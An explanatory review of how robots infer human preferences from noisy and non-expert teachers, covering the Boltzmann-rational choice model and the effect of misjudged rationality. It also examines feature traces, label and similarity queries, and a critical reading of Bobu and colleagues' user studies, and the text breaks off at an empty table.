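# Learning preferences from noisy and non-expert human teachers

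## How a machine infers preferences from a fallible teacher

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. That person, the teacher, might guide a robot's arm through a task, stop it before it breaks something, or pick the better of two attempts. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control systems and to Stuart Russell, who introduced it to artificial intelligence in 1998 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Early methods assumed a perfect teacher, but real teachers misjudge distances, struggle with joysticks and forget about a laptop at the edge of the table, and most have never taught a machine before. Some of these mistakes average out with more data, while others consistently lead the machine towards a preference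 the teacher does not hold.

### Rewards, features and why nobody writes them down

A reward function scores states or behaviours by how much the teacher wants them. For a robot carrying a mug of coffee across a desk, the score might drop as the mug tilts and drop again as the arm nears a laptop. Tilt and distance from the laptop are features, measurable aspects of a situation that a reward may depend on. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of features,

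$$R(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \theta_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s),$$

where $s$ is a state, each $\phi_i$ is a feature and each weight $\theta_i$ expresses how much the teacher cares about it. Adding up $R$ over the states of a movement gives the score of the whole movement. Once the features are fixed, learning the teacher's preferences means finding the weights.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that having an engineer set the reward weights by hand is difficult or impossible for most real tasks. Even pushing a peg into a hole, with a camera image as the only input, needs a reward that engineers usually have to learn from data. When a task involves other people, users may not be able to identify what they want by introspection. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that no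 designer can list in advance every feature that a robot's eventual users will care about. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that even a reward someone has written down is only one more piece of evidence about what that person meant.

The other shortcut is to skip the reward and copy the teacher. Behavioural cloning fits a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, directly to the teacher's actions. This may be enough for a robot that will only meet the situations it trained on. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives the usual reason for learning a reward instead, which is that the designer does not know where the robot will end up working, and a reward can be optimised afresh in a new place. If somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, a cloned movement may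 pass straight over it, while a robot that has learned "keep away from the laptop" can plan a different path.

A second difference between copying a teacher and inferring a reward matters more when the teacher is bad at teaching. A machine that copies a clumsy teacher perfectly will be just as clumsy, while one that infers a reward can in principle treat some of what it saw as error and do better than the demonstrations. It can do this only if it has some model of how teachers err.

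### The noisy-choice model

The standard model treats everything a teacher does as a choice. In the account of Jeon and colleagues, a comparison is a choice between the two movements on the screen. A demonstration is a choice among all the movements the teacher could have made, and switching the robot off is a choice between that and letting it carry on. The probability of picking option $c$ from a set $C$ rises exponentially with its reward:

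$$P(c \mid r, \beta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher is equally likely to choose any option, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the teacher approaches picking the best option every time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a teacher who settles for "good enough" by fixing how far the choices fall below the best reward on average and assuming as little as possible beyond that. A teacher whose choices fall further short has a lower $\beta$. For demonstrations that unfold step by step, researchers usually apply the same formula to each action and replace $r$ with the total reward the teacher can expect after taking that action.

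With two options, $A$ and $B$, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)])}.$$

The model is still the default. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for both demonstrations and comparisons, and Bajgar and colleagues base their method on it. Many systems omit $\beta$ from the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

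For example, a person can carry a mug to the far end of a desk by a long route around a laptop or a short route over it. The long route gives this person exactly 1 more unit of reward. The person takes the long route 50% of the time at $\beta = 0$, 73% at $\beta = 1$, and 95% at $\beta = 3$.

A machine watches one trip and has to infer which of two routes the person prefers. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the long route is better by 1, or the short route is better by 1. The person takes the long route. By Bayes' rule, the machine multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The size of the update depends on $\beta$, which represents how reliably the machine assumes the person picks the better route. If it assumes $\beta = 1$, the probability of the first hypothesis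 rises from 50% to 73%. If it assumes $\beta = 3$, the same trip raises the probability to 95%.

### Overrating and underrating the teacher

Suppose the person's true $\beta$ is 1. On 27% of trips the person takes the short route by mistake, and a machine that assumes $\beta = 3$ then assigns 95% probability to the wrong hypothesis. One measure of the error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine gives to the truth, averaged over the trips it might see. A machine that ignores the trip and stays at 50% scores 0.69 (lower is better). With the correct $\beta$ of 1 it scores 0.58, and with an assumed $\beta$ of 3 it scores 0.86. Learning from the trip is worse than ignoring it when the assumed $\beta$ is above about 2.2. Underrating the teacher does less harm, since an assumed $\beta$ of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61.

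The same asymmetry holds well beyond the two-route example. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that when a teacher makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks at least exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If the teacher is perfect, the true reward remains a best explanation of the data at any assumed $\beta$, however low. As expected, in their simulations on small grids, a machine acting on what it had learned lost much less true reward when it underestimated $\beta$ than when it overestimated it.

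Bajgar and colleagues found something similar with a different algorithm. They paired four kinds of simulated teacher, from random to optimal, with four assumed values of $\beta$ and measured how much probability the trained machine put on the truly best action. With few demonstrations, the machine did best when $\beta$ was set to underestimate the teacher's rationality. With more data the pattern was less clear, though slight underestimation still looked safer than overestimation.

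A wrong $\beta$ matters less as choices accumulate. After $n$ independent trips, $k$ of them by the long route, the log odds for "long is better" are $\beta(2k - n)$. The assumed $\beta$ therefore changes how sure the machine is, but not which hypothesis it favours. A teacher with a true $\beta$ of 1 will choose the wrong route on six or more of ten trips only about 3% of the time.

$\beta$ and the size of the reward are hard to tell apart because only their product enters the formula. A person who takes the long route on 95% of trips may have a $\beta$ of 3 and a preference of strength 1, or a $\beta$ of 1 and a preference of strength 3. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for demonstrations in general: a learner that misjudges how random the teacher is learns the teacher's reward multiplied by a constant, provided the learner's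 limits on the size of a reward leave room for it. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which behaviour is best, so the error is harmless when the machine has plenty of data and is free to choose the scale of the reward. The warning about overconfidence applies when data are few and the scale is fixed beforehand, as in the mug example.

Getting $\beta$ wrong also causes problems when a machine learns from several kinds of input, because the machine has to weight each kind by its reliability. Measuring $\beta$ requires a known reward. Ghosal and colleagues provide one in a calibration phase, where they tell the teacher what to aim for and see how often the teacher achieves it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) confirms that $\beta$ cannot be identified without such a reference.

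### Four ways for a teacher to go wrong

The only kind of failure the noisy-choice model describes is noise, meaning unsystematic error that scatters choices around the better option, such as when the teacher's hand slips or attention wanders. A noisier teacher has to give more examples, but under the model their choices still favor the better option on average.

Systematic biases, of which short-sightedness is a common example, push choices in a predictable direction. If the person with the mug prefers the long route but underrates the risk of a spill, they might take the short one 60% of the time. After 100 trips the expected value of $2k - n$ is $-20$, and a machine that assumes $\beta = 1$ gives odds of several hundred million to one against the truth. More demonstrations make this worse. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found with simulated teachers that treating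 a biased teacher as merely noisy can leave a machine with a less accurate picture of the reward than it had before it saw any demonstrations.

The line between noise and bias is not sharp. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models teachers whose errors depend on features of the behaviour they are judging. For example, a teacher might judge slow movements reliably but come close to guessing on fast ones. The paper leaves the question of how often non-experts make such errors to future user studies.

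A teacher may also know what to do but be unable to make the machine do it. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick for the first time may want to move a mug around a laptop but swing it over the laptop instead. Hong and colleagues give an unfamiliar control interface as a case where the robot infers the wrong goal. These errors need not be random. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) starts from the observation that actions that look poor may be close to optimal given the person's mistaken idea of how the controls respond. If the person wrongly expects the arm to drift right and keeps steering left to compensate, the error is consistent and looks just like a bias to the learner.

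How skilled a teacher appears therefore depends partly on the interface. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people teach by two methods in a grid world. They gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and comparisons by choosing between two options. Their comparisons were close to optimal, but their demonstrations were much less reliable. Compared with using the default $\beta$ of 1, fitting a separate $\beta$ for each method improved learning from demonstrations but made no real difference for comparisons. The score again measured the behaviour that the learned reward produced, and seven people is a very small sample. Still, nothing in the study suggests that a single "rationality" number per person should hold across interfaces, and I would not expect it to.

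The last failure can occur without the teacher making a wrong move. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and lets its distance from a laptop vary between demonstrations. They do care about the laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard. Later the robot keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the teacher neglected the distance or didn't care about it, and more demonstrations from the same distracted teacher will not resolve this. Distance from the laptop is then an underspecified feature, meaning one that matters to the teacher but that the teaching data contain little about. Sometimes the environment causes the problem, for instance when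 the laptop sits in a corner that no demonstration goes near.

### What "expert" means

Studies of novice teachers are hard to compare because "expert" has at least three meanings.

One kind of expertise is knowledge of the task. The user study in *Versatile Demonstration Interface* (2024) recruited manufacturing experts to try out a new device for teaching robots. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues worked with care providers who taught a robot assistive tasks, and counted them as non-experts. The care providers presumably know far more about care than the engineers do, but they lack experience of teaching robots.

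Robot studies usually define expertise as experience with the interface. *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (2019) sorted nine participants into three levels by their history with robots, and the top level required earlier practice in kinesthetic teaching, which means moving the robot's arm by hand. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) counted people with robot programming experience as experts, which included 40% of its 40 student participants. People can also have one kind of robot experience without another. Of the 16 people in the user study of *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025), 14 had never taught a robot by demonstration, yet 7 had interacted with a robot before and 6 were familiar with robot arms.

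Expertise can also mean knowledge of the learning algorithm. Bobu and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone who knows how their method works and therefore which examples will help it most. Their non-experts were new to the method, but they all had a technical background and received instruction in it. A finding that these novices teach nearly as well as experts would therefore be little evidence of how well people who have never used a robot would teach.

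Theoretical papers add to the confusion by calling any demonstrator, good or bad, an "expert". In Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, the expert is a computer program.

### Scoring what the machine learned

To check an inferred preference, an experimenter must compare the learned reward or feature with a known ground truth. Asking people what they want does not reliably provide one. Chan and colleagues note that the same biases affect reported preferences and other behaviour, so an experimenter who misjudges those biases will stay wrong about what the person wants. Researchers therefore program a simulated teacher with a reward they choose, or tell human participants what to want. A simulated teacher makes only the kinds of errors that its programmers included. Instructed participants have a clearer goal than most users would, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only features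 they had described to people beforehand.

When the true reward is known, the most direct measure is reward error. Bobu and colleagues sampled 10,000 states within the robot arm's reach and took the mean squared difference between the learned and true rewards. Two rewards can differ by this measure and still favour the same behaviour everywhere, for example when one is double the other. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between rewards that ignores such differences. They proved that a small distance limits how much true reward a machine can lose by acting optimally on the learned one, provided the comparison covers the situations the machine will meet.

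A more common measure is how well a machine behaves when it optimises the learned reward. The experimenter scores this behaviour with the true reward, and the shortfall from the best possible score is the regret. A bad reward can still score well on this measure. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the machine learns the order A, C, B. The machine goes to A, so its regret is zero. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. A correct reward can also score poorly if the optimisation fails.

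A learned reward that agrees with the teacher's judgements does not always produce a good policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), learned rewards sometimes failed to produce good policies even when they correctly predicted over 99% of unseen comparisons.

Much of the evidence on novice robot teachers uses another measure, the success rate of a policy that copies the teacher's movements without inferring a reward. If a robot copies a novice's movements and delivers the mug nine times out of ten, the novice has taught it to deliver mugs in that setting. The success rate doesn't show whether the novice minded the mug passing over the laptop. A low success rate also would not be evidence that a reward learner, given the same movements, would have inferred the wrong preference.

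## Experts and novices teaching a robot arm single features

A robot that already has the right features only needs to learn their weights, which takes much less teaching than learning everything from scratch. When a feature is missing, someone has to teach it. Bobu and colleagues built a method that lets users teach features one at a time, and compared what novices taught the robot with what the researchers taught it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method and described the same user study more fully. Both papers score a learned feature against a known formula, so the results measure what the robot inferred rather than how well it copied a movement.

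### Why people move the arm instead of giving numbers

Bobu and colleagues argue against the obvious way to teach a feature, which is to have a person score many robot positions from 0 to 1 on, for example, how strongly each counts as "over the laptop", and then fit a neural network to the scores. The network would need more labels than anyone would want to provide, and people are bad at putting precise numbers on their preferences. Somebody who scores one position 0.6 may well score a nearly identical one 0.8 ten minutes later.

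Putting positions in order is easier. In a feature trace, the teacher moves the robot from a state where the feature is strongly present to one where it is absent. To teach "over the laptop", the teacher places the robot's hand directly above the middle of the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The method assumes only that the feature never gets stronger along the way:

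$$\phi(s_0) \ge \phi(s_1) \ge \dots \ge \phi(s_n).$$

A good set of traces is varied. To teach the laptop feature, an expert moves the arm outwards from the laptop in several directions, starting at several heights. Giving the same trace ten times would teach the robot no more than giving it once.

A trace differs from a demonstration of the task because the teacher deliberately includes bad states. To teach "keep the cup upright", the teacher starts with the cup upside down, which nobody would do while delivering coffee. Good demonstrations avoid bad states, so they contain little information about what makes those states bad.

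Some features don't decrease steadily from full strength to zero along any path. The teacher can then give the feature's values at the start and end of a trace as percentages of its range. This means using numbers again, but only two per trace.

### From one movement to hundreds of comparisons

The robot records a trace as a sequence of states. Any two of them form a comparison, because the earlier state should have at least as much of the feature as the later one. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the journal version, yields 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces yield 4,650. (The conference paper puts the average at 39 states, which would make it 7,410.)

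The ordered pairs don't compare values across traces, so one trace could run from 10 down to 5 and another from 3 down to 0 without breaking any ordering. The learner therefore also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. With ten traces, this adds 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, or 90 tied pairs.

The learner represents the feature as a small neural network and turns its values into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the feature in place of the reward and setting $\beta$ to 1. The result, $P(s \succ s')$, is the probability that $s$ has more of the feature than $s'$. Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss with two parts:

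$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log P(s \succ s') \; - \; \lambda \sum_{\text{tied}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big].$$

The first sum gets smaller as the network gives earlier states higher values than later ones. The second is smallest when the two states in each pair have the same value, so that both probabilities are one half. Since there are so few tied pairs, training could produce a feature whose starting values differ widely between traces. The researchers corrected for this by adding each tied pair five times and setting $\lambda$ to 10. In the example above, the tied pairs then have a combined weight of 90 × 5 × 10 = 4,500, close to the 4,650 of the ordered pairs.

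Real traces wobble, and the loss allows for this because a pair in the wrong order adds only a limited amount to it. Suppose the network rates one state 2 units above another. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the trace has them in the same order and 2.13 if it has them in the opposite order. The network can incur a few of these larger penalties when most other pairs support its ordering. If the teacher's hand drifts back and five consecutive states out of 31 come out in reverse order, 10 of the 465 pairs are wrong and 455 are still right. A learner that treated every pair as a strict rule could not fit both this trace and a clean one through the same place.

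This protects against noise, but much less against a mistake that the teacher repeats. If someone starts every laptop trace at the laptop's edge, the learner infers from the tied starts that the feature peaks there. If someone always lifts the arm while moving it away, height and distance change together, and the network may learn height. Varying the traces helps with the second mistake, but not with the first if every trace still begins at the edge.

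### What an expert could teach on the physical arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with an expert in the algorithm, on a physical robot arm with seven joints. The expert taught six features:

- height above the table
- how far a coffee cup is from upright
- horizontal distance from a laptop, up to 30 cm
- the same laptop feature, tested with the laptop in a place where it had never been during training
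- horizontal distance from a person, reaching three times as far in front of them as to the side
- horizontal distance from two objects, with a weaker penalty for passing between them

The researchers collected 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the two objects. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes, ten for each size, and tested them on 10,000 states, many of them far from any trace. They divided the mean squared error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1.0 means training brought no improvement and 0 means no error.

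Networks trained on the largest number of traces had far lower errors than untrained networks (F(1,113) = 372.01, p < .0001). The F statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them. For most features, the error also fell as the number of traces grew (F(8,526) = 21.14, p < .0001). Height above the table and distance from the laptop needed only four traces.

Bobu and colleagues also found that results varied less between larger subsets, and concluded that the method becomes less sensitive to which traces it receives. That is plausible, but the sampling exaggerates the effect. Two sets of ten traces drawn from a pool of 20 share five on average, so features trained on them would be more alike even if the method were just as sensitive.

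The feature with two objects was still hard to learn. From ten traces, the network learned the general shape but not the finer structure. Its input was 27 coordinates, covering every joint of the arm and the objects on the table, and many of them change together whenever the arm moves. When the researchers cut the input to the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, the network learned the finer structure too, which suggests that the teacher was not the main problem.

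The other features had this kind of help from the start, because the researchers trained each network only on positions or only on the orientation of the hand, whichever the feature depended on. When the networks received both, accuracy fell sharply for the person feature and the moved laptop. An automatic rule for choosing the input was right about 85% of the time and made learning worse when it was wrong. An inaccurate feature is therefore poor evidence of a bad teacher unless the learner is already known to be able to learn that feature from good traces.

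### The twelve novices

The researchers had planned to test novices on the physical arm but moved the study online because of the pandemic. Twelve people from the campus community, all technically trained but new to the algorithm, used a cursor to drag a simulated copy of the arm. Eleven were men, and all were 18 to 30 years old.

Participants first received a video and a manual with examples of traces that lead to good and bad teaching. In a ten-minute practice session, they saw a 3D picture of a feature called "human", which was the horizontal distance from a person up to 30 cm, and gave ten traces to teach it. The researchers then showed them what the robot had learned, explained what had gone right and wrong, and offered another try, which everyone declined.

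In the study, each participant gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from the laptop, and the stretched version of distance from a person. They got no feedback until they had taught all three.

The practice exercise was very similar to two of the three test tasks. The "human" and "laptop" features use the same formula centered on different objects, and the third feature is the practice feature stretched in one direction. Participants had just discussed the practice exercise with an expert, which a person unpacking a robot at home would not be able to do.

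For comparison, Bobu and colleagues trained twelve features per task on their own expert traces in the same simulator and added twelve untrained networks per task, for a total of 108 with the novices' 36 features. The novices' errors were much closer to the experts' than to those of the untrained networks. The three groups differed clearly in an analysis of variance (F(2,103) = 132.75, p < .0001). In pairwise comparisons using Tukey's test, which corrects for multiple comparisons, the untrained networks were worse than both the experts and the novices (p < .0001 each), while the experts and novices did not differ significantly (p = .0964).

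### Were the novices as good as the experts?

Bobu and colleagues say they expect some loss of quality with non-experts, and later describe the novices' performance as degraded. They do not claim that novices teach as well as experts, although the last number could be read that way.

The large F value comes mostly from the difference between taught features and untrained networks, which are easy to outperform. For experts versus novices, p = .0964 means that if the two groups taught equally well on average, a gap at least this large would appear in about one study in ten. It does not mean that the groups are probably equal.

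The p-value, with 36 features in each group, implies a gap of roughly half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures the scatter that remains after allowing for group and task. The corresponding 95% interval runs from just below zero to about one standard deviation, so the data are compatible with both a negligible gap and a large one. Without Tukey's correction, the same comparison would have given a p-value of about .04. To show equivalence, the researchers would have needed to set in advance the largest gap that would not matter, and then show that the whole interval lay within that limit.

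The true uncertainty is probably even larger. The degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis had no term for the individual participant, so it treated three features from one person as three independent results. But someone who is clumsy with the cursor will probably be clumsy in all three tasks. The twelve expert features for each task were not independent either, because they all came from one pool of 20 traces.

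The experts were also an unusual benchmark because they had developed the method and knew exactly what the learner needed. From each pool of traces they produced in the simulator, they selected twelve sets of ten that led to errors similar to those on the physical robot. Their scores thus reproduce expert teaching on a real arm, while the novices' scores include the difficulty of using a mouse and a flat screen. Several novices said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found it frustrating to produce them with the interface. The study overstates how much inexperience hurt the novices' teaching if ordinary expert traces from the simulator were worse than the selected ones, and understates it if they were better. The papers report only the selected sets, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

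The choice of features also matters. The participants taught three features that the researchers had defined, all of them distances. Bobu and colleagues say that people can easily give informative traces for a distance, but that this is harder for something like slowing down near objects. They add that people may find it cumbersome to trace a feature that switches on abruptly, such as a hard constraint, and may not know how to trace an abstract one such as comfort. The novices did not teach the feature with two objects, which even the expert had trouble teaching.

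The study is good evidence that technically trained people, after some coaching, can teach a robot a simple distance with ten traces. It does not establish how much worse they are than experts. A separate question is how much the remaining errors matter when a robot combines several such features into a reward.

### Better teachers were more confident

Participants rated the experience on a seven-point scale, answering eight questions before they saw the learned features and eleven afterwards. Bobu and colleagues identified "good teachers", who did better than average on all three features. They were more certain that the robot had learned the right feature, even before they saw the result (p = .001). They were also more inclined to think they had taught successfully (p = .0203) and found teaching easier (p = .0202).

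This is a comparison within a group of twelve, and the researchers ran a test for every question. After a standard correction for eight tests, the threshold for significance is about .006, and only the first result meets it. If that result holds up in a larger study, a robot could ask teachers how sure they are and give less weight to traces from those who have doubts. This would take less effort than the calibration phase of Ghosal and colleagues, in which the teacher first has to pursue a known goal, but it would also be much cruder.

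### Asking for labels instead of movements

Moving the arm frustrated the novices. A robot can avoid this by asking people to judge scenes instead, most simply with a yes or no. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) uses yes-or-no answers to teach nine spatial relations, such as "near", "above" and "upright". The person sees objects in a simulator and says whether the relation holds. A small network learns from these answers and from exact object positions, which only the simulator can supply. The small network then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and a larger network learns from them to recognise the relation in the kind of sensor data a real robot has.

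After 500 labels, the larger network classified at least 80% of new scenes correctly for most relations, compared with 50% for guessing. An expert user can label 500 scenes in about ten minutes. Arranging the scenes oneself takes five times as long, but it can be worth the effort because most relations are rare in randomly generated scenes. For seven of the nine relations, those scenes contained on average only eight positive examples for every hundred negative ones.

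The teachers in these experiments were computer programs that knew the right answers. The researchers imitated novices by reversing a share of the labels at random. The method still worked at error rates of 1% to 10%, but the learned relations were much worse at 25%.

Even a 10% error rate is a lot when positives are rare. If a person labels 500 random scenes with the ratio above, the relation holds in about 37 of them. A teacher who gets one answer in ten wrong says yes to about 33 of these and to about 46 scenes where the relation does not hold, so most of the yeses are false. The method reduces this problem by choosing its own scenes, some close to the boundary of what it has learned so far and others that are variations on earlier positives.

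Bobu and colleagues caution that random reversals may be a poor model of how people make labelling errors, and for "near" they almost certainly are. The programmed teacher stops counting objects as near when they are 30 cm apart. A person who draws the line at 50 cm would disagree with it about every scene between those distances and no others. More labels from this person would only bring the robot's learned threshold closer to 50 cm, and the small network would apply that threshold to all 80,000 automatic labels. This counts as a systematic bias in an experiment, but 50 cm would be the correct threshold in that person's own home.

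### Asking which behaviours are alike

Traces and yes/no labels only work if someone can say what the feature is. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, try to do without this. A person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most alike. A network turns each movement into a short list of numbers, and training brings the lists for the matching pair together while pushing the third away. If $A$ and $P$ are the matching pair and $N$ is the odd one out, the loss is

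$$\max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big),$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two lists. The loss reaches zero once $N$ is further from $A$ than $P$ is, by at least the margin $\alpha$. Since neither member of the pair is special, the learner adds the same term with $A$ and $P$ swapped.

Ten people from a campus, most of them with a technical background, answered 100 similarity questions each. The true features were height above the table and distance from a laptop. A network trained on all 1,000 answers was twice as good at predicting these features as an untrained one (p < .0001). A reward trained on a participant's comparisons also predicted that person's other comparisons better when it used the trained network, even if the researchers had left that person's similarity answers out of the network's training (p = .043). But the benefit was much smaller than with simulated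 teachers. The study had no expert group, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from inexperience.

Some participants found that movements looked more or less alike depending on the viewing angle. Others struggled to weigh the two features against each other. If one movement matches a second in height and a third in distance from the laptop, the answer depends on which feature the person thinks is more important. The questions were meant to identify what people notice, regardless of what they prefer, but the two are hard to separate in such cases. The researchers also concede that, by telling participants about both features beforehand, they had more or less created the mental picture they were trying to recover.

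In the same paper's simulated experiments, networks that first learned from ordinary preference comparisons were often a worse starting point for learning new rewards than untrained networks. Bobu and colleagues suspect that these networks had picked up features that merely correlated with the simulated teachers' preferences.

### Asking about features in words

If the robot and the person already share a list of features, the robot can ask about them. Before collecting labels, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues asked their simulated teachers three questions, such as whether the size of the objects matters. If the answer is no, the learner can drop size from its input. These answers sped up learning for all nine relations. The simulated answers were always correct, but a person who wrongly says no would remove information that the relation depends on, and later labels could not easily make up for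 it.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added feature questions to comparisons between two trajectories of a car. In a lab study, this led to better outcomes than comparisons alone after the same number of rounds. Participants said they would do the extra work of answering the questions to help the car learn.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people compare single features. They say which of two mushrooms they prefer, and then which mushroom's size they prefer. Each answer about a feature adds a Bradley-Terry term to the loss. This method requires a reward in which every feature contributes separately, like the weighted sum that many reward learners use.

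In the trace and similarity studies, the researchers chose the features and explained them to the participants. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes a user study that gave participants more freedom, asking them to teach a robot how their own preferences about its distance from a person and from a stove change with the context. The experimenters had no ground truth for these preferences, so they asked participants to rate how well the robot had captured them as it trained on more of their answers. These ratings measure participants' satisfaction with what the robot learned, which may differ from whether it learned correctly. The confidence of the better teachers in the twelve-person study suggests that people can partly tell whether they have taught well. But participants in that study also tended to become more confident in their teaching after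 seeing a picture of the result.

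## From novice-taught features to a whole reward function

A robot that has learned what "over the laptop" means must still learn how much the person minds it. It has to combine that feature with others into a reward, and any error in the feature carries over into the reward. In two experiments, Bobu and colleagues built rewards from the features their twelve novices had taught and measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. The novices' features clearly helped when the robot was missing only one feature, but the benefit was no longer reliable when the robot had to learn every feature from traces.

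### How the robot sets the weights

In the first experiment, a person corrects the robot by pushing its arm while it carries out a task using the features it already has. The robot computes the most efficient push that would have changed those features in the same way. If the actual push was much larger, the robot estimates a low $\beta$ and infers that the person was reacting to something it has no feature for, though a clumsy push could also lower the estimate. It then prompts the person for traces, learns the new feature from them, and uses the original push to estimate how much that feature matters.

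The features in these experiments measure things to avoid, so it is easiest to think of each weight as a penalty $w$. If $\Phi(\tau)$ is the total of a feature over the planned movement and $\Phi(\tau_H)$ is its total after the push, the new penalty is

$$w' = w - \alpha\,[\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a push reduces the total for "over the laptop" from 8 to 3 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the penalty rises by 0.5. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which after a round of teaching is the new one.

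In the second experiment, the robot starts with no features. The teacher gives traces for each feature and then demonstrates the whole task a few times. The update has the same form, but it compares the average feature totals of the demonstrations with those of movements the robot plans under its current weights. If the demonstrated movements are over the laptop for less time than the planned ones, the update raises the laptop penalty. The robot then plans again with the new weights, and the process repeats for 50 rounds.

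Bobu and colleagues compared both versions with deep IRL, which represents the reward as a neural network and learns it from demonstrations alone. Deep IRL also contrasts demonstrations with the robot's plans, but it adjusts every parameter of the network, so it must learn the features and their weights at the same time.

### One missing feature

The first experiment had three tasks, each with a different missing feature: distance from the laptop, height above the table, and the stretched distance from a person. The true reward weighted the missing feature and one known feature equally. The robot also knew a second feature, the tilt of the cup, which had a true weight of zero and tested whether the learner could ignore an irrelevant feature. Deep IRL received the known features as well. The researchers scaled all rewards to the range 0 to 1 before measuring the squared error.

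They began with expert traces from the physical arm. The rewards learned from these traces were closer to the true reward than those from deep IRL at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.53, p < .0001). Deep IRL did worse despite receiving more raw data, since an average demonstration contained 61 states and an average trace contained 31. It also did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. Movements planned with the trace-based rewards also scored better on the true reward (F(1,596) = 14.98, p = .0001).

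The researchers then swapped in the features that novices had taught in the simulator, while an expert still supplied the corrections that set the weights. The resulting rewards were more accurate than those from deep IRL (F(1,62) = 41.25, p < .0001), even though deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm.

This is a large effect. The degrees of freedom fit a comparison of 36 novice-based rewards with 30 from deep IRL, which would make the gap about 1.6 standard deviations. A gap this size would probably remain in an analysis that accounted for each novice having taught three features. For the novices, however, Bobu and colleagues report only reward error and did not check how well a robot would move when it planned with these rewards.

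### Every feature from scratch

In the second experiment, the true reward depended on height above the table in the first task, added the laptop in the second, and added the person in the third, with all features weighted equally. The robot learned each feature from ten traces a novice gave in a simulator, and it learned the weights from an expert's demonstrations. Deep IRL again learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm, but this time it had no known features.

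With expert traces from the physical arm, the trace method had again produced more accurate rewards than deep IRL (F(1,535) = 148.84, p < .0001). It needed one, two or three demonstrations in addition to its traces, depending on the task, while deep IRL used up to 10, 20 or 30. But deep IRL learned the one-feature task well with enough demonstrations. Movements planned with the two kinds of reward did not differ significantly in quality over all three tasks, and the trace method had an advantage only when the researchers left out the one-feature task.

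With the novices' features, Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference in reward error between the trace method and deep IRL. They give no test statistic, so a reader can't work out how large a difference the data would allow. A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in the other don't prove that the novices' features did worse in the second. That would require a direct test of the change, and the comparison method had changed as well. The second experiment also included a task that deep IRL could solve on its own, which would shrink any average advantage for the trace method.

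Still, there are good reasons to expect noisy features to do more damage in the second experiment.

### Illustration: how feature errors add up

As a hypothetical example, suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, the reward is the average of its features, each learned feature has a mean squared error of 0.04, and the robot's weights are exactly right. If the reward has $k$ features, its error at any state is the sum of the feature errors divided by $k$.

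With one learned feature next to one exact feature, the error at each state is halved, so the squared error is a quarter of 0.04, or 0.01. With $k$ learned features and no exact ones, the result depends on how the errors are related:

$$\text{reward error} = \frac{0.04}{k}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is 0 if the errors are independent and average out to zero, and 1 if all features are wrong by the same amount in the same direction at every state.

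| Features in the reward | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
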